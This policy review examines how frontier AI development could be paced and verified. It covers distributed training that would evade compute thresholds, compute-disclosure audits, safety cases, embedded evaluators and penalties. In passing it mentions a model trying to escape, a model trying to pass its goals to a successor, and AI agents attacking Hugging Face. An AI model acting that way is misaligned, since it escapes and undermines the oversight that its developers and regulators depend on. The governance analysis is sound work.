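Limits on training compute usually rely on frontier training needing a huge cluster, which inspectors can find from its power use or satellite images. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) tests whether a developer could avoid detection by dividing the work among many small sites. Each site can stay within the limit for unregistered hardware even though the model they train together breaks the limit on training. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, some of whose researchers proposed the strict treaty that the paper uses as its test case.

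The treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Rahman therefore assumes each site has 16 H100-equivalents and an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and the sites then average their changes. This greatly reduces the data they exchange, but the copies diverge, and training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows.

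The model also limits how long a secret run can last. If chips, algorithms and budgets are improving, a long run will lose to a shorter one that starts later with better methods and more money. The longest worthwhile run is:

maximum length in years = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware efficiency + growth of software efficiency + growth of spending)

The growth rates are logarithmic. At recent rates of 1.37-fold, threefold and 3.5-fold a year, the limit on training time is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under the treaty these rates fall to 6, 50 and 3 per cent a year, which raises the limit to 740 days. A treaty that slows the whole field therefore also gives an evader more time to train.

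| Threshold | Sites needed | Hardware cost | Ordinary training that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (proposed treaty) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 (SB 53) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

In the bottom two rows, the last column is lower than the threshold because small sites have little memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model on much more data than is ideal. It would spend $3.8 billion to cross the Californian threshold with a model only about as good as one that could be trained in a normal data centre with a fifth of the compute. Rahman thinks this measure penalises moderately overtrained models too heavily, since they are cheaper to run, but the model in the bottom row is trained on about 51 times the ideal amount of data for its size.

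Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold with hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold. This is well supported for 10^24 operations. The hardware costs assume 740 days of training. In four and a half months, the two-site operation would do less than a fifth of the same work, so an evader with only that much time would need at least five times as much hardware. The paper extrapolates a long way to reach 10^26 operations, the top of the range, because the largest published run with this kind of method used 4.8 × 10^23, about 200 times fewer.

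The incentive to evade a measure also matters. SB 53 requires reports and carries penalties of up to $1 million, so nobody would spend billions to avoid it. This kind of evasion threatens strict limits, such as a treaty or a hard ceiling on training, which would also add the most time. Rahman thinks chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections together could make such evasion detectable again.

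### How far ahead the leaders are

A domestic measure delays a capability worldwide only until a developer it doesn't cover reaches the same capability. Published estimates of the American lead range from three months to about a year, mostly because they measure different things.

The lowest figure comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a public proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of general benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, so part of the gap reflects the time since the last release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both figures leave out unreleased models, and Raschka warns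 that developers may have reached these scores earlier in private.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, found that the leading open-weight model on an index of cyber tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A planner worried about AI-assisted hacking should use this figure rather than the three months for general benchmarks.

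The AI Futures Project puts America's overall lead over China at four to eight months, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang, puts it at six to nine. Both estimates compare countries rather than kinds of licence. The AI Futures Project also estimates that if American companies halted, Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up, longer than the lead itself, because much of their progress comes from copying American models and algorithms.

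### Slowing the leader slows its followers

These two estimates imply something about how dependent the followers are. If closing a six-month gap takes 12 months once the leader stops, Chinese developers would move at about half their present speed with nobody to follow. A simple way to extend this to a partial slowdown is to assume that half of their speed is their own and half depends on the leader's:

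follower's speed = ½ + ½ × leader's speed

Under the 15 per cent cap, American developers would move at about 0.31 of their present speed, so their followers would move at about 0.66 of theirs. A capability now six months away for the leader and a year away for a follower would then take the leader about 19 months and the follower about 18 and a half. The follower would get there first, but the cap would still delay the capability by more than 12 months. If the follower's speed didn't depend on the leader's, it would arrive after 12 months and the delay would be only six.

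With a lead of three months instead of six, the same calculation gives a delay of about nine months if followers depend on the leader and three if they don't. Whether followers depend on the leader therefore matters about as much as the size of the lead. Nobody has measured this dependence well, and it may weaken as Chinese developers do more of their own research.

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, uses game theory to explain why a one-sided slowdown fails. That conclusion is strongest when a rival can continue unaided. An essay called *America First* argues instead that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, so slowing American developers would probably slow open models elsewhere too.

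Theft could erase the lead much faster than copying does. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to stop a government from stealing their models, so a race to superhuman AI might give China the same systems almost immediately. If developers used a slowdown to improve security, they could have a larger effective lead than if they had raced.

### Whether a compute advantage makes slowing affordable

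In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, argues that counting months leaves out the main American advantage, which is compute. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI systems do more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks would make its research about 1.9 times faster at equal capability. That is roughly the square root of 3.5, in line with the middle value of *a* in the earlier estimates.

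On this argument, an American developer could cut its research compute by about 70 per cent and still work as fast as its Chinese counterpart. The 15 per cent cap would cut that compute 4.4-fold, or by about 77 per cent. The American developer's research would then be about 11 per cent slower than its rival's, so its lead would shrink gradually.

Compute moved out of research could run AI workers in the economy and the armed forces. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and American developers together matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for other uses.

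Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow development, since OpenAI has lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. This argument may help persuade national security officials, but if a steadier pace reaches the same capability on the same date, safety research gains no time, though the work along the way may be safer.

Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its compute in a single project while American companies compete. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* supports this worry, arguing that concentrated compute matters more than national totals and that China has enough chips to match the scale of leading American training runs. But if the United States had nine times China's compute, any American developer with more than a ninth of the American total would still have more than all of China. CSIS also expects a frontier model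 to need millions of chips by 2030, which would make pooling harder. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A country with far fewer chips can therefore match individual models while falling behind in how widely it uses AI and how many approaches it can try.

Parrack also asks what would happen if America lost its lead by accident. The AI Futures Project answers that American companies could speed up again if China were about to pull ahead. That would work only if the government noticed in time, and public benchmarks may miss a strong model that a Chinese developer has not released. Planners should therefore keep some of the lead in reserve. If the lead is six months and officials need two to detect a change and respond, they can safely use about four.

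The whole argument also fails if export controls fail, which is another of Parrack's objections.

### What export controls have done

In an older forecast, the AI Futures Project estimated that American export controls had raised the cost of computing power for Chinese companies by about 60 per cent, and expected Chinese chipmakers to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. National totals are consistent with a large effect. RAND put the American share of compute at 77 per cent and the Chinese share at 12 per cent in 2025, while Epoch AI's figures imply a ratio of about seven to one. Some of that gap would exist without the controls, because American companies have more money to spend.

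The controls have changed the lead in chips much more than the lead in months. If compute triples every year, a developer with 3.5 times less compute is about 14 months behind in hardware, yet most estimates put Chinese models less than nine months behind. Copying probably explains part of the difference. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap could reach nine months as controls combine with a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training on another model's outputs. The two policies work better together because copying partly makes up for missing chips.

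Smuggling weakens the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is about a million chips, or ten times the number in the large American cluster that CSIS uses for comparison. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. Investigators have looked into whether Megaspeed's chips reached China, and the company denies that they did. Croucher concludes that America should accelerate, but a government could equally respond by enforcing the controls and using the larger lead to slow down.

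The direction of policy is unclear. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between using the controls as bargaining chips with China and enforcing them firmly, but presents a middle path as more likely than either. Anthropic wants tighter controls and action against distillation, both of which would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

Decisions about chip policy could matter more to the lead than most safety rules do. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that safety rules add at most 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training, while chip policy could leave the American compute advantage anywhere from 1.7-fold to 30-fold. This is a good reply to people who oppose light safety rules because of China but support selling it chips. It does not show that a strict compute cap would have a similarly small effect,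 because losing three quarters of its research compute would set a developer back far more than a 2 per cent rise in training costs.

A large lead can also make agreement harder. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and argues that the United States must be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual one. Export controls can allow a longer domestic slowdown, but the AI Futures Project thinks such a slowdown adds at most a year or so, while an international agreement could add years or even decades.

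### When only the careful developers slow down

Slowing only the leading developer delays a dangerous capability at most until the next developer reaches it. Suppose three companies would reach it in months 10, 11 and 13, and only the leader slows down, by six months. The capability then arrives in month 11, just one month later than it would have, and a company that chose not to slow down has it first. If all three slowed down by six months, the capability would arrive six months later.

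A single company's restraint can therefore delay the frontier by no more than its lead over the next developer. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this limit is low. A company that isn't in the lead adds no delay by slowing down, unless the others copy its work or slow down too.

AI Impacts points out that progress brings a developer revenue and investment and helps it keep its researchers. A careful company that falls behind might therefore have less money for safety research and less influence over other developers. How much this matters depends on whether the company would have handled the dangerous capability better than its rivals, which outsiders cannot easily judge.

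An agreement among all the leading companies would solve the problem as long as it held, but the AI Futures Project warns that if one company broke a voluntary agreement, the rest might return to racing. A law is more stable, although uneven compliance can still reduce the time it adds. For example, three developers might each be six months from a capability when a cap takes effect. If two comply and take three times as long, while the third hides enough compute to take only twice as long, the capability arrives after 12 months instead of 18. The law has still added six months, but the developer that cheated gets the capability first.

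## Check whether compliance can be verified and enforced

A developer gains from hiding compute only if it can get away with it. That depends on what inspectors check, what they can see, and what happens to a company they catch. Six questions cover most of this for any bill or company promise:

- What do inspectors measure? Two of them will usually agree on how old a model is, but they may disagree about whether it is safe.
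- Who does the measuring? A company's own staff have less reason to be strict than a government agency does.
- What can they see? The AI Futures Project lists levels of access that range from public documents to a desk inside the company and devices that record traffic between chips.
- What happens after a breach? A critical report, a fine and an order to stop training are very different threats.
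- How soon does it happen? A fine that arrives in three years may come after takeoff has finished.
- Who can repeal or waive the rule? A company can drop its own promise in an afternoon, while repealing a federal law takes an act of Congress.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that does badly on the fourth and fifth of these. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate every frontier model before release, but it could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could release the model anyway. If CAISI had enough staff to finish only 10 evaluations a year and developers released 30 models, 20 would go out without a finished evaluation.

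Vague terms can also delay enforcement. The institute cites a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents a company must report.

### How verified compute disclosure would work

Lifland points out that even a waiting period requires an audited record of how a company uses its chips, because an auditor has to know that no chip is running a model that is too new. The proposed record is called a verified compute allocation disclosure, and Larsen and Dean describe four steps for producing one.

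The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry lists the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also includes the code, the data and links to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. An auditor needs these links to trace experiments launched by an agent back to their source. For customer use, the company records which model answered and whether it will train on the conversation.

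In the second step, classification, staff convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. People and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and the company estimates how much of its compute sat idle.

The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of the projects it did not count as capability research. Larsen and Dean suggest sampling about 30 projects, with larger ones more likely to be chosen.

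In the last step, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and, as a separate task, that there are no other chips.

The table shows how the company in Larsen and Dean's example divides its compute, in per cent, before and after it moves compute away from capability research. The columns add up to slightly less than 100.

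| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64 | 19 |
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

Larsen and Dean concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They claim that extra checks could still keep the error to about 6 per cent.

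If that means 6 per cent of all compute, the error is too small to confuse the first column with the second, because the share of capability research falls by 45 points between them. The error matters more for judging how much delay a cap produces. A company that reported 15 per cent could be using 21, which would shorten the delay by about four months, much as the disguised outsourcing described earlier would.

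### Why classification is the weak point

Auditors can check the number of chips against purchase records and electricity bills. It is harder to establish what a computing job is for, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and the company's researchers understand it far better than an auditor does. A company can also understate its capability research without lying. If its staff count every doubtful job as safety research, the reported total for capability research may be far too low even though each decision looks reasonable.

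Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that still slows AI progress when companies reframe their work to avoid being covered. The definition doesn't rely on predicting whether each activity will improve capabilities, which they consider infeasible. When in doubt, they would count an activity as capability research, because wrongly excluding one does more harm than wrongly including one. They say counting all of a company's work would be simplest, but companies could then do no safety research outside the cap. If their definition proves too hard to apply, they would drop some of its exemptions, such as the one for narrow safety work.

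The random sample of projects gives some protection. Suppose a company has mislabelled a tenth of the compute it reports as other work. A sample of 30 projects would then include at least one mislabelled project about 96 per cent of the time. But readers have to recognise it from the company's own description. If they recognise one such project in four, the chance of catching the company falls to about 53 per cent per report. Further reports help less than independent checks would, because readers who accept a misleading description in March will probably accept it again in April.

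Some customers also pay the developer to keep no record of their conversations. The log still shows how much compute they used, but an auditor can't read what the model did for them.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that rival governments may need to know more than the total number of operations used in training and the split between training and customer use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose much more intrusive checks for the treaty that Rahman tested. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to monitored chips until tamper-resistant monitoring devices were ready. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and require approval and monitoring for any other run above 10^22 operations. Inspectors would have less to classify, because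 they would mostly need to tell training from ordinary use. But the treaty would also ban some research on algorithms, which brings the classification problem back. The Institute for Progress recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and starting government research programmes on verification, which suggests that much of this technology is still missing.

### Rules that count and rules that judge

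A compute cap or a waiting period relies on a number. Producing that number takes judgement, as the trouble with classification shows, but then anyone can see whether the company is over the limit. Under a rule based on safety cases, an assessor decides whether a company's argument is good enough, and two competent, honest assessors may disagree.

The AI Futures Project describes how a limit on risk itself might work. Several outside organisations would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a set period would cause an irreversible catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates and require the company to keep it below a ceiling, such as 1 per cent a month. If three companies each operated at that level, the total risk would reach 40 per cent after about 17 months.

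Nobody could check those estimates against results. A company whose true risk of catastrophe was 1 per cent a month would have an 89 per cent chance of getting through a year without one, and a company whose true risk was 3 per cent a month would have a 69 per cent chance. A year without catastrophe would therefore give assessors little evidence of which kind of company they had been watching.

The choice of assessors could also decide the outcome. If three assessors with equal weight put a company's risk at 0.5, 1 and 3 per cent, the average is 1.5 per cent and the company has to slow down. Without the third assessor, the average is 0.75 per cent and the company can carry on.

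Rules that limit something countable, such as compute, are also harder to abuse. The AI Futures Project notes that a compute limit applies to every frontier company equally, so a government can't easily use it to punish a company it dislikes. An official could still take a bribe to ignore a breach, but the breach would be in the records. Bias is very hard to prove when an assessor accepts a weak safety case.

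The amount of compute a company uses is only loosely related to how dangerous its AI is. A company could stay under a compute cap while running a model that had already tried to escape. A cap would also restrict a company that had found a much safer way to build AI as much as it restricted a reckless competitor.

### The dispute over safety cases

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project called a risk ceiling, enforced through safety cases, its best guess at the ideal way to regulate. Such a rule would slow companies most when AI was most dangerous, and would reward precautions other than delay. For example, if a company caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor, the right response would be to withdraw that model, which a compute cap would not encourage. But the group thought the system would need a lot of preparation, and warned that a bad version could crowd out rules that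 are harder to game.

In November the same group's blog published a much more negative assessment, Westover's *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026). He mainly argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while companies pressed them to say yes. He expects that companies would continue much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

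He also thinks that even a perfect test of each model would not be enough. Thieves can steal a company's algorithms even if it never uses a dangerous model, and a company that plans to stop just before the danger point may find that it is less able to stop than it thought. A promise to stop later is less convincing to rivals than stopping now. As a stopgap, he would accept a six-month waiting period, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a strict limit on research compute.

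These positions are close. The August proposal already put a pause and compute limits before risk ceilings, and Westover wants to develop a science of risk assessment while the simpler limits are in force. The main disagreement is over how much harm premature risk ceilings would do.

Amodei disagrees with Westover on a more basic point. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, it makes sense to regulate those things directly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he called for mandatory tests for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, leans the same way. According to elifland and romeo, when he argues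 for blocking the internal use of new models, he mostly has in mind a system based on risk assessment. Such a rule would let a company use a model that had passed, so safety researchers would get better tools sooner.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts but doesn't really argue that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly.

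If Westover is right about the science, an honest assessor would have to reject every safety case for a dangerously capable model, and the rule would amount to a ban. It would become a stamp of approval only if assessors yielded to pressure and accepted those cases anyway. So the dispute depends largely on whether an assessor could refuse a leading company and enforce the refusal, and the best evidence would be a case in which one did.

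Until then, a law could apply a compute cap to everyone and let risk assessments tighten it but never loosen it. A mistaken approval could not then let a company exceed the cap. But the cap would slow safe work as well as dangerous work, which worries supporters of risk-based limits.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Any of these rules works better if inspectors can see what is happening inside a company. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic said it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has no veto over what they publish, although it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

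OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

How useful these arrangements are for checking a pacing rule depends on what the assessor can examine, what is redacted and when the report comes out. An assessor limited to studying model behaviour might never see the chip logs. Redaction is a lesser problem, because the share of compute that goes to capability research reveals little about how a company builds its models, and an agreement could exempt that figure from redaction. Delay could matter more. If a company broke a 60-day waiting period and the report came out two months later, the company would already have benefited.

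Anthropic has started to publish some of the figures that embedded evaluators are supposed to monitor. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute.

The filing for Anthropic's planned share sale is a second source, and false statements in such a filing can bring serious legal trouble. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the filing divides an $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 between research and serving customers. Larsen and Dean want compute disclosures made through this kind of channel, but such a split doesn't show how much of the research improved capabilities.

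In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that talk of verification is premature because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She wants outsiders to investigate the major questions themselves and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly evaluator. She offers METR's report on the OpenAI agents' attack on the company Hugging Face as a good example, but even that report described its methods without including the prompts or code.

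Her objection is much stronger against safety cases than against compute disclosures, because a claim like "15 per cent of our compute went to capability research" is precise enough that it could be false.

The companies also granted this access voluntarily. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's August post pointed out that a company can cooperate while the findings do it little harm, then narrow the access once an audit would limit its training. Another replied that bank examiners don't have this problem, because the law gives them the right to enter. Amodei's proposed law would require embedded evaluators, which would answer the objection if companies could not withdraw the access later.

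### Whether the penalty is large enough

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

The detection rate here has to be the share of breaches that end in a paid fine. If auditors notice half of all breaches, a regulator can prove 60 per cent of those, and officials pursue 80 per cent of the proven cases, the company pays a fine for only 24 per cent of its breaches.

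SB 53, as enacted in 2025, allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows much larger penalties. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

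Neither law caps compute. To see whether penalties of this size would enforce a cap, suppose a company with Anthropic's compute bill hides 5 per cent of its compute from one for six months. That compute costs about $445 million. Assume, for illustration, that each dollar of it is worth a dollar more to the company in research than in serving customers, so the company gains $445 million by cheating. The table shows how likely the maximum fine must be to make cheating unprofitable.

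| Breach | Gain | SB 53, one violation | AI Act, turnover of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a report | $200,000 | 20 per cent | under 0.1 per cent |
| Hiding 5 per cent of compute for six months | $445 million | Cannot deter | 30 per cent |
| Reaching the market three months early | $3 billion | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |

SB 53's penalty is reasonable for a law that mainly requires reports, but it would be far too small to enforce a cap. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies first put compute disclosures into the safety framework that SB 53 already requires. If reports were due every two weeks, a company that lied for six months would file 13 false ones. Even if a court imposed the maximum penalty for each, the company would pay $13 million, about a thirty-fourth of what it had gained. This calculation supports Larsen and Dean's view that the disclosures should move to a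 channel with real liability as soon as possible.

The European fine could deter moderate cheating if auditors were good. But the 24 per cent chance from the example above is less than the 30 per cent needed. The fine could also arrive too late, since a company that expects to have superintelligence in two years may not care much about a fine in three years.

A smaller fine can deter a breach if the company also loses what it gained. Suppose a company that hid research compute had to pay a fine and also give up an equal amount of research later, losing the whole benefit. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the fine needed to deter the $445 million breach would fall from $890 million to $445 million. An immediate order to stop training would be an even stronger deterrent. The European Commission can restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it, but a company could keep using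 that model for research elsewhere.

High penalties can also make up for limited inspection. The AI Futures Project thinks interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify compute shares if the government were willing to punish violations harshly. Hiding a large research programme usually takes many people, and each of them could report it.

### Who has the authority, and how long a rule takes

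The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could, with almost no preparation, require companies to pace AI development. Commenters on its post disputed whether any law allows this. One pointed out that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or limits on capability, so an agency would have to stretch an older law. The two obvious candidates are the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Emergency Powers Act does not authorise tariffs, which makes other ambitious uses of it riskier. Congress designed the Defense Production Act to make factories produce more, whereas a compute cap would use it to limit computing in data centres.

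Another commenter replied that the government had already been stopping companies from releasing models, even without a specific law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic had them back in service 19 days later. Officials can reverse such an order as quickly as they issue it, so a planner can't count on it for months of delay.

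A new federal law would be more secure and much slower. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened corporate accounting rules, about eight months after Enron collapsed, which was unusually fast. An agency then has to publish a draft rule, collect comments, answer them and issue a final version. The first commenter estimates that this takes 12 to 24 months. If Congress started in December 2026 and moved as fast as it did after Enron, the rule would be ready between August 2028 and August 2029. Some of the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect the Automated Coder to arrive before then, so even a fast law could come after takeoff starts. The commenter thinks four to six years is more realistic. A court could also suspend the rule while companies challenged it.

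This can take less time. Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the September 2001 attacks. It could also write the cap and penalties into the statute, so that they apply before an agency finishes the detailed rules. Agencies can skip the comment period if they show good cause, though courts examine such claims closely. States can move faster than Congress. California's legislature took up SB 53 in early 2025, and the law was in force by January 2026. But a later federal law could override a state law.

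Companies and auditors can build the logs and test the classification before any of this happens. Larsen and Dean argue that a later law would be faster to write if companies had already tried out a disclosure system. The trial would also save time after the law passed. If auditors needed six months to learn a company's systems and started only when a cap took effect, they could not properly check it for the first six months, and the capability that the cap was meant to delay might be only six months away.

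## Compare what developers did with what they would have done anyway

To judge whether a cap changed what a company did, an evaluator has to estimate what the company would have done without it, which social scientists call the counterfactual. Confirming that the company obeyed the cap is not enough, because it might have stayed under the cap anyway. Before a measure takes effect, the estimate can only come from a forecast. Afterwards, evaluators can also look at what developers did, and evaluators who prepared in advance will learn much more from it.

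### Setting up the comparison

A usable counterfactual includes dates and amounts, such as "Without the cap, this developer would have started its next pretraining run by March and used about 60 per cent of its compute for capability research." The claim that companies "would have raced ahead" without the rule is too vague to check.

The developer knows its own plans best, so the evaluator needs them in writing before anyone drafts the rule. A company could file them with an auditor every quarter, listing the start dates and sizes of its large runs, its division of compute and its hiring targets. The auditor would open the file only if a measure took effect. A company that writes its plans after hearing about a bill has a reason to exaggerate them. It could claim that a training run it always meant to start in March had been planned for January, and so appear to have given up two months.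 Chip orders and power contracts are better evidence, because a company has to pay for them. Amodei said that the run Anthropic delayed by six weeks had been due in November, but he gave that date only after the company had decided to miss it.

Plans also slip without any rule. If a developer's last six large runs started five weeks late on average, and the first run under a new rule starts nine weeks late, we can attribute about four weeks of the delay to the rule.

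The other standard method is to compare developers that a rule covers with developers that it doesn't. Suppose covered developers took four months between frontier models before a law and six months afterwards, while uncovered developers went from five months to six. Something other than the law, perhaps a shortage of chips, slowed both groups by a month, so the law caused only one month of the covered developers' two-month delay. This method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

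That assumption is weak in AI because the companies affect each other. If half of a follower's speed depends on the leader, as in the earlier rough calculation, a cap that slowed the leader by 69 per cent would also slow an uncovered follower by about 34 per cent. Subtracting the follower's slowdown from the leader's would then show only about half of the cap's effect on the leader.

Safety practices also spread between companies. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that he encourages this by asking recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei says those companies then become more interested in the practice. If that is true, a rival that seems like an unaffected comparison may already have copied part of what the evaluator is trying to measure.

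There are also very few companies to compare. If one of five frontier developers pauses and then falls further behind its trend than the other four, that would happen by luck one time in five. If a measure covers two of the five, there are only ten possible pairs, so even the strongest possible result would happen by luck one time in ten. Researchers normally want that chance to be one in twenty or lower.

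Finally, AI changes too fast for old trends to reliably show what would have happened. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who in the summer of 2026 ran a simple regression on model release dates. It predicted a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. Hammond questioned whether that pace made sense, but anyone who used the prediction as a baseline would conclude that all developers had since slowed down sharply.

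### Indicators that are expensive to fake

An evaluator should look for changes that a company would be unlikely to make just for show, such as leaving chips idle. A company can announce a slowdown for free, but at the rate Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, leaving a tenth of its chips idle for two weeks would waste about $70 million.

| Indicator | What a real slowdown looks like | What can mislead an evaluator |
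|---|---|---|
| Start dates of training runs | Runs start later than the filed plan, by more than the usual slippage | The company calls the same work "post-training" or "a test run" |
| Share of compute for capability research | The share falls, and so does the total amount | Staff relabel research, or total compute grows |
| Staff moves | Senior researchers leave capability teams and stay away for months | AI agents take over their work |
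| Cancelled or smaller runs | The company rents out or resells the capacity it had reserved | The run had already failed for technical reasons |
| Pace on capability indices | Several models in a row score below the trend | Scores are noisy, and the strongest models may be unreleased |

These indicators are most useful together. If a company postpones a training run but still uses as much compute for capability research, it has probably moved the chips to other experiments. If it moves fifty researchers to safety and its capability research continues at the same pace, either those researchers were not the bottleneck or AI systems have replaced them.

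Capability indices come closest to measuring what planners care about, but they are imprecise. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which the best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. On that trend, a two-week delay would lower the best score by about half a point. In November 2026 the record jumped from 169 to 174 when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. That jump equals more than four months of progress at the usual rate, so nobody could detect a two-week delay in the scores.

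### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Other industries have made voluntary promises for much longer, and far better data exist for some of them. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studies a programme that American chemical companies created in October 1989, after the industry's reputation had collapsed, partly because of the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990.

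Every member of the industry's main trade association had to adopt the programme, Responsible Care. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to set up procedures and employ specialists, but set no pollution targets. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside had to check it. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

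King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories had to report toxic emissions to the government whether or not they had joined. They used reports from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme started. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility with others in the same line of business, allowing for size.

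The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but it was mostly firms outside the programme that sped up their cuts. After allowing for size and other differences, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, and members only about 2 points faster. When King and Lenox analysed individual facilities instead of firms, the figures were 13 and 6. An evaluator who compared only the industry's totals before and after 1990 might have missed this difference and called the programme a great success. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to join.

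They attribute this to opportunism. Membership made good and bad companies look alike to outsiders, so a heavy polluter could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

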